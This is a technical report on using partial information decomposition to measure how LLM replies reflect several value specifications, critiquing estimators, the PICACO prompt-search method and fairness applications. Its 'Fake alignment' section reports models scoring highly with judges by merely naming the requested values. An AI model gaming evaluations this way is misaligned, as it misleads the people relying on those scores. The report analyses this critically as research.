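Lorenz and colleagues test two main corrections for counted data. Extrapolation repeats the calculation on half and a quarter of the data, then extends the trend to an infinite sample. In the example, the approximation gives a false synergy of 0.141 bits with 500 replies, 0.283 with 250 and 0.566 with 125. The bias doubles each time the sample halves, so the extrapolated value is zero. The other correction shuffles the data so that replies are no longer paired with their specifications, recalculates the atoms and subtracts the result. With enough data, extrapolation tends to leave synergy slightly too high and shuffling slightly too low, so the two give a rough range. Lorenz and colleagues recommend a weighted combination of them.

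Their rule of thumb is that the sample should be larger than 4 × (target groups) × (values per source)². The example has 500 replies but would need more than 800. With 500, the rule allows at most 31 groups.

SLIDER falls far short of this rule. With ten groups for the answer and ten for each source, it would need more than 4,000 samples, but it normally has up to 50. The approximation breaks down at this size, predicting a bias of 12.9 bits when an answer with ten groups can hold at most 3.3 bits of information. The true bias may be much smaller, because steps and answers are closely related and many combinations never occur. Still, Halder and colleagues describe no bias correction or shuffled comparison in their estimation step. When they doubled the number of groups from 10 to 20 for one reasoning step, using a larger sample, the largest atom stayed the same, as they emphasise, but synergy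 rose from 0.118 to 0.335 bits and redundancy from 0.362 to 0.503. Bias would be expected to increase synergy in this way, although finer groups may also have captured real information.

Shuffling also shows how much the estimates vary by chance. In the example, most shuffled samples would give between 0.16 and 0.26 bits for the pair, so an uncorrected estimate of 0.25 bits from the real replies could be due to chance.

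Exceeding a shuffled null model shows only that the specifications carry some information, because shuffling removes their separate effects as well as any combined effect. Under MMI, the two-bit copy has a full bit of synergy, far more than any shuffled sample would have, even though each specification controls its own feature. To test for a combined effect, the experimenter needs a null model that preserves each specification's separate effect, such as simulated replies from a model that follows each specification independently.

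### Gaussian and neural estimators

Another option is to keep the embeddings as continuous numbers instead of sorting them into groups. If the variables are jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a multidimensional bell curve, their covariances determine every atom, so there is nothing to count. Sheelo, Golan and Pakman (2026), in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form*, derive an exact formula for this case. It compares how much variance in the target remains once each source is known:

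U1 = ½ Σ max(0, log₂ λᵢ) and U2 = ½ Σ max(0, −log₂ λᵢ).

Each λᵢ is the variance that remains in one direction of the target's space after learning V2, divided by the variance that remains there after learning V1. If V1 leaves a quarter of the variance in a direction and V2 leaves half, λᵢ is 2 and V1 has half a bit of unique information in that direction.

The formula avoids a slow numerical search, but sampling bias remains. Sheelo and colleagues applied it to brain scans of eight people looking at natural images, with about 9,000 images per person. The sources were the left and right primary visual cortex, and the target was a later visual area. For the left-hemisphere target, total information averaged 242.2 bits before bias correction and 115.1 after. Synergy fell from 73.4 to 23.6 bits, and redundancy was the largest atom after correction. When they shuffled the data so that the target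 had no relationship with the sources, the uncorrected total was still 127.2 bits, almost exactly the amount the correction had removed from the real data, and synergy was the largest part. Correction brought every atom in the shuffled data to within about 1 bit of zero.

*Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) introduced a bias correction that it describes as heuristic. Lorenz and colleagues found that this correction could leave errors as large as 30–40% of the true total, because it assumes that the non-synergistic information has the same proportional bias as the total. Their replacements need repeated calculations, so speed matters. With the closed formula, the full analysis of the brain scans took 14.5 minutes, compared with a projected 21 days for the fastest earlier method.

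The Gaussian assumption is a more serious problem for value specifications. A specification that is either on or off doesn't follow a bell curve, and covariances capture only linear relationships. In exclusive-or, every pair of variables has zero covariance, so a Gaussian estimate would be zero for every atom, even though the true synergy is 1 bit. Lorenz and colleagues also found that the Gaussian method could give atoms that weren't credible for discrete data.

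Neural networks can learn more complicated relationships. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) explain in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that other methods struggle because, without simplifying assumptions, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With just three levels per dimension, ten dimensions would have 59,049 combinations. Text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions.

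Abdelaleem and colleagues find that neural estimators can work in high dimensions if the relationship between the variables depends on only a few underlying dimensions. In their tests, 256 samples could be enough for variables with 500 dimensions each. The relationship between candour and encouragement might be that simple, but nobody can assume so in advance. To check whether an estimate is reliable, Abdelaleem and colleagues recalculate it on subsets of the data and flag it as unreliable if it drifts.

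Counting creates false synergy, but InfoNCE, a widely used neural estimator, can create false redundancy. Its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of samples it processes at a time, which is 7 bits for 128 samples. If there are 100 versions of each specification and the model follows both, each specification carries 6.64 bits and the pair carries 13.29, so co-information is zero. If the estimate for the pair stops at 7 bits, co-information appears to be 6.64 + 6.64 − 7 = 6.28 bits, which would indicate redundancy.

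Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, avoid the problem of unique replies by using only multiple-choice questions. They reject grouping open-ended answers because the atoms might reflect the grouping more than the model. They decompose the information that an image and a question give about a model's answer, for 26 models on four benchmarks. To see what the model would answer from the question alone, they replace the image's embeddings with random noise that has the same average and spread. They replace the question's embeddings in the same way to test the image alone. They then use a neural network to search for the distribution that BROJA requires.

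Xiu and colleagues also check the atoms against a measure outside the decomposition, the accuracy a model loses when the image is removed. On two benchmarks, models with higher synergy lost more accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.74. On the other two, the correlations were only 0.46 and 0.40. An experimenter could do something similar with value specifications by having a model choose among four prepared comments on the short story. The probabilities would then be easy to calculate, but the test would measure how the model chooses comments, which may differ from how it writes them.

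### Letting a language model supply the probabilities

A language model can assign a probability to a text that nobody has written before by multiplying together the probabilities of each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) use such probabilities in semantic PID, which appears to be the published method closest to a decomposition for value specifications.

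Goodall and colleagues selected the 325 claims that had exactly two supporting premises from a set of student essays with annotated arguments. They treated the premises as the sources and the claim as the target. For each claim, they used the small model Llama 3.2-3B to calculate the probability of the claim's wording given neither premise, only the first, only the second, and both. The increase in log-probability over the case with neither premise is the information that the premises give about the claim.

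On average, the first premise gave 0.84 bits per token, the second 0.82 and the pair 1.34. Using MMI, Goodall and colleagues report mean redundancy of 0.63 bits, unique information of 0.20 and 0.19, and synergy of 0.32. Averaging first and then applying MMI would give redundancy of 0.82 and synergy of 0.51, which is more than half again as high as the synergy they report. Their lower figures imply that they applied MMI to each claim before averaging, and their printed examples suggest that they replaced negative redundancies with zero.

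Goodall and colleagues describe the positive synergy as showing that the premises together give more information than the sum of their separate contributions. In their figures, the premises together give less, 1.34 compared with 0.84 + 0.82 = 1.66. Under MMI, positive synergy means only that two premises together predict the claim better than the better one alone, which would also happen if each premise predicted a different part of it.

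As a null model, Goodall and colleagues paired each claim with premises from other essays, five times. Redundancy fell to 0.12 bits, so premises that support the same claim seem to share information about it. But synergy rose from 0.32 bits for the real premises to 0.51 bits. They explain that unrelated premises give almost no information separately, so MMI counts any general benefit of having two texts in front of the claim as synergy. They argue that the real premises may still combine in meaningful ways. That may be true, but their synergy score can't show it when unrelated premises score higher.

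They repeated the analysis with two other models:

| Scoring model | Redundancy | Synergy | Redundancy minus synergy | Redundancy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.633 | 0.321 | 0.312 | 0.121 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 0.174 | 1.208 | −1.034 | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.301 | 0.808 | −0.507 | 0.015 |

All three models give positive synergy and far more redundancy for real premises than for shuffled ones, which is what Goodall and colleagues mean by replication. They warn against comparing the sizes of the atoms across models. However, the same premises and claims are mostly redundant according to one scoring model and mostly synergistic according to the other two. The choice of MMI cannot explain this difference, because redundancy minus synergy is co-information, which does not depend on the redundancy measure.

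Individual claims can give strange results. In the examples printed by Goodall and colleagues, the claim "keeping our pace higher is important" has the highest synergy. One premise makes this wording less probable, so its unique information is negative, at −0.78 bits per token, while the other premise's is 0.30. Synergy is 2.61 bits, more than the 2.13 bits that the two premises give together, because the atoms must sum to that total and one of them is negative. Goodall and colleagues advise caution with such values in small samples.

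The estimates also depend on how one removes a source. Semantic PID deletes the missing premise from the input, whereas masking leaves it there but prevents the model from using it when reading the claim. Masking raised the average information from each single premise to more than 6.5 bits per token, because the hidden words still change the claim's position in the input, which affects its probability. Most of this increase cancels when calculating synergy, but the remainder changed average synergy from 0.32 to −0.09 and reversed the sign of synergy for 59% of the claims. An experimenter who masked a value specification might therefore measure the effect of its length.

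For claims with three or four premises, Goodall and colleagues use a simpler index, which is the information from all the premises together minus the sum of the information from each one alone. It averaged −0.34 bits with two premises, −0.87 with three and −1.41 with four. Unlike co-information, this index distinguishes three identical sources (−2 if each carries 1 bit) from a rule that records whether the number of heads in three coin tosses is odd (+1). It needs only one extra calculation per source, so it would be practical for a list of ten values.

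### Four probabilities for two specifications

To apply semantic PID to values, one would replace the premises with value specifications and the claim with a model's reply. For a request x and a reply y, the four quantities are:

L0 = log₂ p(y | x)

L1 = log₂ p(y | x, candour)

L2 = log₂ p(y | x, encouragement)

L12 = log₂ p(y | x, candour, encouragement)

Candour gives L1 − L0 bits, encouragement gives L2 − L0, and the two together give L12 − L0. Suppose that for one reply L0 is −120, L1 is −112, L2 is −115 and L12 is −104. The gains are then 8, 5 and 16 bits. Under MMI, redundancy is 5 bits, unique information is 3 bits for candour and 0 for encouragement, and synergy is 8 bits.

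This would mean that each specification makes the wording of the reply more predictable to the scoring model, and that having both helps more than having either one alone. It would not mean that the reply is candid or encouraging, since a reply that only claims to be could raise the probability just as much. If a different model wrote the reply, the result would describe only the scoring model's predictions and would not show that the specifications had influenced the writer.

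These gains also differ from the mutual informations in the coin-toss experiment because they compare each prompt with one that has neither specification, whereas mutual information compares it with the average over all the prompts. The same four probabilities can give the correct comparison if the model that wrote the replies also scores them. Then p(y) is the reply's probability averaged over the four prompts, and its probability given that candour is on is the average over the two prompts that contain the candour specification. Averaging the resulting log-ratios over many replies estimates the mutual informations without the upward bias that comes from counting. If neither specification affects the model's replies, the four probabilities are equal and every estimate is zero.

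Suppose the prompt for the reply above contained both specifications. The reply is 256 times as probable with both as with candour alone, and more than 2,000 times as probable as with encouragement alone, so it reveals both coin tosses almost perfectly. Each specification gives about 1 bit and the pair gives about 2, so redundancy minus synergy is close to 0. With the gains in semantic PID, this difference is 8 + 5 − 16 = −3.

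The corrected calculation is also flawed, because it counts small differences in wording whether or not they relate to candour. These differences add up over a long reply until they reveal the specifications, so the total could reach 2 bits for a model whose feedback had hardly changed. In a reply of 300 tokens, an advantage of 8 bits is less than 0.03 bits per token, which the reader might never notice. An experimenter would still have to decide which features of the reply matter.

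### Replacing the reply with judge scores

Using a judge model's scores as the target makes that decision explicit. If the judge gives each reply a pass or fail for candour and for encouragement, there are only four possible outcomes. With 500 replies, the false information falls to about 0.013 bits for the pair and 0.004 for each specification. If the judge instead gives finer scores, from 0 to 10 for each quality, there are 121 possible outcomes, and the false information for the pair rises to about 0.52 bits.

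The judge will also make mistakes, and their effect depends on whether they are related to each other. In the two-bit copy, the model names the plot hole and praises the dialogue only when told to. If the judge gets each score wrong 10% of the time, independently, it behaves like the careless clerk. Each specification's unique information falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, but under BROJA the errors create no redundancy or synergy.

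Shared errors can move information between atoms. Suppose the judge accepts criticism as candid only if the reply also praises something. The reply's true candour depends only on the candour specification, which should have 1 bit of unique information about it. But the judge passes the reply for candour only when both specifications are on. Its candour score therefore follows the AND rule, and under BROJA this error alone replaces the unique information with redundancy and synergy.

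Shared errors also affect simple success rates. If 70% of replies meet each value, and the two are independent, 49% meet both. Suppose that in a random fifth of cases, the judge copies its verdict on encouragement into the candour score. The pass rate for candour stays at 70%, but the share that appears to meet both rises to 0.8 × 49% + 0.2 × 70% = 53%. Checking the average score for each value against human ratings would not reveal the error, so the experimenter has to compare the two verdicts on the same replies. Using a separate judge for each value may help, though two judges built on similar models could still make the same errors.

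The judge should not see which specifications were in the prompt. If it does, it may give credit for candour only because the prompt asked for it, and the scores will then carry information about the specifications even if the replies carry none.

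## Total correlation as an objective for meeting several values

Judge scores can also guide a search for better instructions. *PICACO* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searches for a single instruction that makes a language model honour up to eight values in the same reply, and justifies the search with information theory. No other published method seems closer to this report's subject, because PICACO concerns what a reply reveals about the values the model was asked to honour, although it does not split information into atoms.

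The problem it addresses is that a model given several values in one prompt often overlooks some of them, even when they don't conflict. The model's parameters stay fixed, and only the instruction changes. For values v1 to vK, a prompt x and a reply y, Jiang and colleagues look for the instruction that maximises

I(v1;y|x) + … + I(vK;y|x) − I(v1,…,vK;y|x).

Jiang and colleagues call this total correlation, a term that normally refers to how far a set of variables departs from independence, measured as the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. For example, two fair coins that always match have a total correlation of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, and two independent coins have none. Strictly, the formula above is the part of the values' total correlation that the reply explains. Jiang and colleagues state that this part reaches its maximum "if and only if" the reply captures the correlation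 across all the values, and that the reply is then as compatible as possible with all of them.

### What the maximum means

With two values, the objective is co-information, which equals redundancy minus synergy. Jiang and colleagues say that subtracting the joint information reduces redundancy among the values, but in the PID sense of the word, the objective favours redundancy and penalises synergy.

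Writing each mutual information as a difference between entropies shows how high the objective can go. Leaving out the prompt, which stays the same throughout, it equals

[H(V1) + H(V2) − H(V1,V2)] − [H(V1|Y) + H(V2|Y) − H(V1,V2|Y)] = I(V1;V2) − I(V1;V2|Y).

Since the last term cannot be negative, the objective cannot exceed I(V1;V2), which is zero if the two specifications are chosen by separate coin tosses. For longer lists of values, the upper bound is the total correlation of the values before anyone sees a reply.

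A model reaches the ceiling whenever someone who has read the reply cannot use one toss to learn anything more about the other. Many kinds of behaviour satisfy this condition, as some of the invented models from the short story example show:

| What the model does | I(V1;Y) + I(V2;Y) | I(V1,V2;Y) | Objective | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows both | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows candour, defies encouragement | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
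| Follows candour, ignores encouragement | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compromises in a conflict | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Follows candour when the two always conflict | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first four models tie, so when the specifications are independent, a maximum score does not show compatibility with all the values. The objective penalises the compromising model, but that model's score would rise to zero if it always followed candour, so the objective scores an outright sacrifice higher than a compromise.

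The claim is more likely to hold when the specifications are correlated, because a model that ignores them all then falls short of the maximum. But the claim still fails in the last row, where the model breaks the encouragement specification in every reply and reaches the maximum of 1 bit.

Jiang and colleagues compute a version that multiplies the sum of the single informations by a weight, β. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they use β = 5. With exact mutual information, the model that follows both specifications would then score 5 × 2 − 2 = 8, as would the defiant model, and the model that ignores both would score 0. For values from Schwartz's theory, they use β = 0.5. The model that follows both would then score 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1, so ignoring both would be the better strategy.

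### What the search calculates

These problems need not appear in PICACO's results, because the program never calculates the mutual informations. Each search uses the same set of values throughout, so their exact mutual information with the replies is zero under every instruction, and calculating it would not help the search.

The search uses 50 prompts and repeats two steps up to ten times. First, the model answers the prompts under the best instruction found so far. GPT-4o-mini, the judge model, scores the answers on every value, and the program keeps the ten best answers to each prompt. Then a language model proposes 15 new instructions, and the program looks for the one that makes the kept answers most probable, giving more weight to answers with better scores. Since commercial models often don't reveal these probabilities, the program estimates them by sampling more answers. Jiang and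 colleagues put the total at up to 1.5 million answers, which cost roughly $250 with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

An answer's score has two parts. The judge term is

β × [log q(v1|x,y) + … + log q(vK|x,y)],

where q(vk|x,y) stands for the probability that someone reading the answer would assign to value vk. In information theory, such a term gives a lower limit on mutual information, because no guesser can do better than the true probabilities allow. When the value is constant, that limit is uninformative. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the inequality says only that zero is at least as large as some number that is zero or less. Better instructions bring that number closer to zero without changing the mutual information.

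Jiang and colleagues obtain q by converting the judge's scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across the values. Taken literally, this makes the judge term measure how even the scores are, regardless of how high they are. Suppose a judge gives the scores in the earlier table of five replies. The vague reply scored 5 for candour and 5 for encouragement, so its probabilities are ½ and ½, and their base-2 logarithms add up to −2. The full reply scored 8 and 7, which gives probabilities of 0.533 and 0.467 and a sum of −2.006. The vague reply therefore ranks slightly higher, although it fails both values at a pass mark of 6 and the full reply passes both. The blunt reply, with scores of 9 and 3, ranks well below both at −2.415.

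Without the conversion, adding the logarithms of the scores would rank replies in the same order as multiplying the scores, which OpenAI's safe-completion training does, and the full reply would win easily. PICACO's instructions raise most scores in the experiments, so something must also push up the overall level of the scores. The example conversations that accompany the instruction probably help, and a language model's tendency to propose instructions that ask for more of every value may help too.

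The other part of the score is a penalty for copying. An embedding model measures how closely the answer resembles a text about the values. For Schwartz's values, this text is the model's own explanation, and for helpfulness and harmlessness it is a set of eight example conversations. The program subtracts this similarity from the answer's score and adds back the similarity of answers the model gives without the instruction, so the penalty applies only to extra copying. The penalty stands in for the joint information, I(v1,…,vK;y|x). Jiang and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound on the information if q is a probability that captures enough of the dependence between the text and the answer. Similarity between embeddings is not a probability, so the proof does not cover the quantity they compute.

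In practice, PICACO looks for instructions that lead to answers whose scores from a judge are good and even across the values, without the answers repeating the values' descriptions. This is a sensible goal that one could state without mentioning total correlation.

### Results on five sets of values

Jiang and colleagues tested PICACO on five sets of values. A Confucian set (benevolence, conformity, tradition and security) and a liberal set (universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation) come from Schwartz's theory. A helpful set contains coherence, complexity, verbosity and helpfulness, a harmless set covers toxicity, bias, information hazards and malicious uses, and the fifth set combines these two. For each set, three models answered 800 test prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 on each value. The table gives PICACO's average score followed by the best score among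 ten alternatives, which include the bare prompt, handwritten instructions and automatic searches.

| Value set | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini-1.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian | 3.788 / 3.713 | 3.471 / 3.530 | 3.785 / 3.842 |
| Liberal | 3.135 / 3.036 | 2.987 / 3.030 | 3.247 / 3.220 |
| Helpful and harmless | 4.257 / 4.286 | 4.110 / 4.114 | 4.317 / 4.303 |
| Helpful | 4.287 / 4.287 | 4.118 / 4.104 | 4.342 / 4.364 |
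| Harmless | 4.173 / 4.177 | 4.112 / 4.095 | 4.305 / 4.245 |

PICACO performs best in seven of the fifteen comparisons and ties for best in another. It is more consistent than any other method, since different methods beat it in different comparisons, but the margins are small. On Gemini, a plain instruction to follow the Confucian values did better than PICACO's search.

A second judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, compared PICACO with four of the alternatives and ranked it first in six of fifteen cases. For Gemini on the liberal values, DeepSeek ranked PICACO fourth of five, while the first judge, GPT-4o, ranked it first. Three human annotators scored a tenth of the GPT-3.5-Turbo answers for the two Schwartz sets. They ranked PICACO first on both, by 3.674 to 3.585 on the Confucian set and 3.186 to 3.145 on the liberal one.

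All these figures are averages over values and replies, so they don't measure joint satisfaction. The scores for individual values are more informative. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and the liberal set, PICACO's answers average 4.41 for universalism and 4.13 for self-direction, but only 2.99 for stimulation and 2.51 for hedonism. The hedonism score is still much higher than the 1.26 from the bare prompt. But if the pass mark were 3, the average scores for stimulation and hedonism would both be too low.

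Llama's results on the combined set show how an average can hide a trade-off. PICACO raised the overall score from 3.978 with the bare prompt to 4.110. Complexity rose from 1.73 to 3.10 and verbosity from 2.81 to 3.25, but the other six values got worse. Helpfulness fell from 3.34 to 3.08, coherence fell from 4.45 to 4.14, and the four harm scores rose slightly. The model's answers became longer and more technical, and the judge rated them less helpful, yet they are better aligned as measured by the overall score.

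Jiang and colleagues also report how much the scores vary across values, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). On lists of two, four, six and eight helpful and harmless values, PICACO's scores varied less than those of Modular Pluralism, a method that prompts several copies of a model with one value each and combines their comments. A judge term that rewards evenness should have this effect. However, a model that alternates between values could also have a low coefficient.

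### Fake alignment

Some answers in the experiments scored well on Schwartz's values by naming them. Jiang and colleagues call this fake alignment, a term from earlier work for models that learn only the surface features of good behaviour. This is the lip service problem described earlier, and the high scores are evidence that judges reward it.

One test prompt asks the model to complete a sentence that begins "When my interactions are compassionate". One method gives the model a machine persona and asks for quick, intuitive thinking. With this method, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered that such interactions uphold benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, and the judge scored the answer 10, 8, 7 and 9 on those values. With PICACO's instruction, the model wrote about kindness, respect and building trust without naming the values, and the answer scored 10, 6, 3 and 6.

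To correct for this, Jiang and colleagues had a judge rate each answer's relevance to its prompt from 1 to 5, then multiplied the average value score by relevance divided by 5. They did this only for the two Schwartz sets, where it changes which method wins. On the liberal set, the persona method has the highest average before the correction, at 3.52, compared with 3.51 for PICACO. But its relevance is only 2.92, so its corrected score is 2.06, the lowest of any method. On the Confucian set, an instruction to think step by step about the values scores 4.07 before the correction and PICACO scores 3.95. After the correction, the instruction scores 3.03 and PICACO scores 3.79.

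The correction seems reasonable, since a list of virtues doesn't answer the user's question. But exact mutual information would have the same weakness as the uncorrected judge, because an answer that only names its specifications still identifies them. The similarity penalty and the relevance rating both counteract this weakness, but neither follows from wanting replies that are informative about values.

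### Judge scores or information

Jiang and colleagues removed parts of PICACO one at a time to see which ones mattered, using GPT-3.5-Turbo and three of the five sets. Here are the most relevant versions, with the bare prompt for comparison:

| Version | Confucian | Liberal | Helpful and harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 3.411 | 2.661 | 3.891 | 3.321 |
| Instructions fixed after the first round | 3.719 | 2.883 | 4.158 | 3.587 |
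| Judge term only | 3.717 | 2.907 | 4.210 | 3.611 |
| No comparison with ordinary answers | 3.691 | 3.141 | 4.217 | 3.683 |
| Full PICACO | 3.788 | 3.135 | 4.257 | 3.727 |

The version with only the judge term, which drops the whole copying penalty, still achieves 0.290 of the 0.406 points that PICACO gains over the bare prompt, or about 70%. The penalty makes most of its difference on the liberal set, where fake alignment is common. Dropping the comparison with ordinary answers raised the liberal score slightly, from 3.135 to 3.141, although Jiang and colleagues say that removing any part always lowers performance.

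Much of the gain doesn't depend on a long search either. Keeping the instructions fixed after the first round gives an average of 3.587. URIAL, which uses a handwritten instruction and handwritten examples without any search, averages 3.583 on the same three sets.

OPRO is the most useful baseline for this question. It also searches for instructions, and Jiang and colleagues had it score candidates with PICACO's judge term, so it tests direct scoring without the rest of the method. Its reported average is 3.653, slightly above PICACO's judge-only version and below the full one. It is unclear which results are OPRO's, because the main table and the detailed scores disagree. On the Confucian set, the main table gives OPRO 3.713, the best baseline score, and Modular Pluralism 3.567. Multiplying out the detailed scores for each value and their relevance gives the same two numbers with the methods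 reversed. The same swap occurs on the liberal set. If the labels were reversed on both sets, OPRO's average would be 3.630, still between the two PICACO versions.

Most of the improvement therefore comes from judge scores, examples and a search, and a penalty for copying adds some more. The ablation cannot show that total correlation is the right way to describe the penalty, because the program would run the same way if its designers had only wanted to discourage copying. A test of the information-theoretic account would need to vary the values, estimate the mutual informations and check whether instructions with higher total correlation produced replies that met more of the values.

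### Values that contradict each other

Jiang and colleagues accept that PICACO struggles with complete opposites, such as "power" and "anti-power", but consider such cases rare. For partial conflicts, they propose splitting each value into a part it shares with the other and a part that conflicts. Helpfulness and harmlessness would share "helpful and harmless", while the conflicting parts would be "helpful but harmful" and "helpless but harmless".

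If c is the shared part and u1 and u2 are the conflicting parts, the objective for two values becomes

I(c;Y) + λ × [I(u1;Y|c) + I(u2;Y|c) − I(u1,u2;Y|c)].

The first term improves on the original objective, because a reply that leaves out the shared part no longer reaches the maximum. According to Jiang and colleagues, a positive weight λ pushes the reply to cover both conflicting parts, while a negative one makes it leave them out and concentrate on what the values share.

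But the expression in square brackets has the same form as the original objective, so it has the same faults. If u1 and u2 vary independently once c is known, the expression's maximum is zero, and a reply that ignores both of them reaches it. If u1 and u2 are always opposites, a reply that follows one also reveals the other, so a reply that sacrifices one value reaches the maximum. A positive λ therefore doesn't guarantee what Jiang and colleagues expect.

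They also warn that PICACO may produce compromises when values conflict strongly. They consider this acceptable when the values matter about equally, though a compromise could leave both values below their pass marks. They haven't tested the extension, but they ran the original method on two opposed pairs, tradition with hedonism and self-direction with conformity, and print sample replies that they judge to integrate the values thoughtfully. A few selected replies can show that integration is possible for those prompts, but not how often it happens.

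### Independence inside the model

*Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation* (2025) tries to make values less dependent on each other, which sounds like the opposite of maximising total correlation. It trains a separate vector of parameter changes for each value and minimises the mutual information between the vectors. The reasoning is that vectors with a lot in common tend to change the same parameters in conflicting directions, so combining them makes the model worse at both values. Independent vectors should be easier to combine in different proportions.

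In PICACO, V1 and V2 are the values that a model is asked to honour, while in Multi-Value Alignment they are sets of numbers inside the model. A developer could therefore train independent vectors for candour and encouragement and then use PICACO to write the instruction. If both methods used the same variables, they would conflict, because PICACO's objective cannot exceed I(V1;V2) and reducing that quantity to zero would leave no room to increase the objective. Neither kind of dependence determines whether a reply meets both values, because a model could store the two values in unrelated parameters and still act on only one of them.

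The similarity between two values' representations inside a model does not reliably show whether the values agree or conflict in its replies. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) compares the directions that represent three values in the attention heads of four models. Helpfulness and harmlessness, which people often describe as conflicting, have the most similar directions, while harmlessness and honesty are nearly perpendicular. Adjusting selected heads nevertheless raised all three average scores for Llama3.2-3B, from 0.465 to 0.545 for harmlessness, 0.570 to 0.621 for honesty and 0.582 to 0.652 for helpfulness.

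Researchers who work on models' internal representations disagree about what to do with the overlap. DisAlign, the method in *Disentangling Consensus and Value-Specific Representations for Controllable Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs*, keeps it. When developers merge models trained on different values, strengthening one value can accidentally change another. DisAlign first extracts a component common to all the values, then divides the rest into parts that developers can adjust individually. Jiang and colleagues propose something similar for contradictory values, but they would split the values themselves rather than the model's internal representations.

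*VC-Soup* (2026) increases agreement instead. It keeps only the training examples in which the same reply is better by every value, trains a vector for each value on those examples, and merges the results. The vectors should then interfere with each other less. However, the filter removes the examples in which the values conflict, and a model could learn from those what to do when it cannot fully satisfy all the values.

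## Earlier uses in fairness trade-offs and groups of agents

The use of PID closest to a study of conflicting values is in research on fairness in machine learning, where definitions of fairness often cannot all hold at once. Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues used PID in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) to study hiring and similar decisions. Dutta and Hamman explain in *A Review of Partial Information Decomposition in Algorithmic Fairness and Explainability* (2023) that PID helps isolate the part of a disparity that critical job requirements do not account for. Two later papers by Hamman and Dutta, from 2023 and 2024, appear to be the first to use PID to study conflicts between fairness goals.

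### Local and global fairness

Federated learning lets several organisations, called clients, train one model together without sharing their records. Suppose two banks train a model this way to approve loans. The model might treat men and women equally across all customers but unequally within each bank, or the other way round. Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, ask when a model that is fair in one of these ways is also fair in the other.

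Let Z be a customer's gender, Ŷ the model's decision and C the bank. Global disparity is I(Z;Ŷ), the information that the decision gives about gender across all customers. Local disparity is I(Z;Ŷ|C), the same quantity for someone who knows the bank. Zero means fair in both cases. With Z as the target and Ŷ and C as the sources, the atoms combine as follows:

I(Z;Ŷ) = U + R

I(Z;Ŷ|C) = U + S

Hamman and Dutta use the term unique disparity for U, the information about gender that only the decision gives. They call R redundant disparity and S, the synergy, masked disparity. Unique disparity counts towards both the local and global totals, so local and global fairness agree about it. They conflict over the other two because redundant disparity counts only towards the global total and masked disparity only towards the local one.

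Each part can occur alone. If both banks have the same mix of men and women and the model approves only men, both disparities are 1 bit, and all of it is unique. Suppose instead that 90% of customers are women at one bank and 90% are men at the other, and the model rejects everyone at the first bank and approves everyone at the second. Men and women fare equally within each bank, so local disparity is zero, but global disparity is 0.53 bits, all of it redundant. If the banks have the same mix and the model approves only men at one and only women at the other, the two biases cancel overall. Global disparity is then zero, while local disparity is 1 bit, all of it masked.

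Hamman and Dutta tested these ideas on the Adult data set, which comes from the 1994 US census. The model has to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They divided the data between two clients in three ways and then repeated the training with a penalty at each client for treating men and women differently. All the figures are in bits:

| How the clients' data differ | Local | Global | Local with penalty | Global with penalty |
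|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random division | 0.0359 | 0.0359 | 0.0062 | 0.0062 |
| One mostly women, one mostly men | 0.0014 | 0.0431 | 0.0110 | 0.0626 |
| One mostly high-earning men and low-earning women, one mostly the reverse | 0.1761 | 0.0317 | 0.0935 | 0.0418 |

Even amounts of information this small can accompany large differences in treatment. Women make up about a third of the data. With that proportion, a bound that Hamman and Dutta prove allows 0.0359 bits to accompany a gap of up to 25 percentage points between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions.

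With a random division, all the disparity is unique, and the penalty removed more than 80% of it. In the second row, nearly all the disparity is redundant, and both totals rose. Hamman and Dutta say the penalty also made things worse in the third row, where most of the disparity is masked. That is true of the global disparity, but the local disparity fell by almost half.

They also calculate the highest accuracy any model could reach under given limits on both disparities. In a simulated case where the clients' mixes differ sharply, no model with zero local and global disparity can exceed 64% accuracy. This calculation shows whether a trade-off is avoidable, and it requires only the two totals, not the atoms.

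The names of the atoms can mislead in less pure cases. Suppose the model approves 70% of men and 30% of women at both banks. If the banks have the same mix of customers, local and global disparity are both 0.119 bits, all of it unique. If one bank's customers are 90% women and the other's are 90% men, the model still treats men and women the same way as before, but none of the disparity is unique under BROJA, the definition that Hamman and Dutta use. The 0.119 bits of global disparity are classed as redundant and the 0.044 bits of local disparity as masked, because the bank now predicts gender so well that someone could imitate the model's decisions by adding noise to the bank's name. The term "masked" is misleading here because it suggests that the banks' biases cancel, when both banks favour men by 40 percentage points.

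The same thing seems to have happened in the experiments. When women's share of the data was the same at both clients, global disparity was 0.0340 bits, all unique. When women made up 10% of one client's data, global disparity was 0.0342 bits, all redundant, with another 0.0262 bits masked. The other quantities Hamman and Dutta report imply that, among people of the same gender, predictions did not depend on the client in either case. The atoms changed because the clients' data changed, while the model's treatment of men and women stayed much the same.

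### Three definitions that cannot all hold

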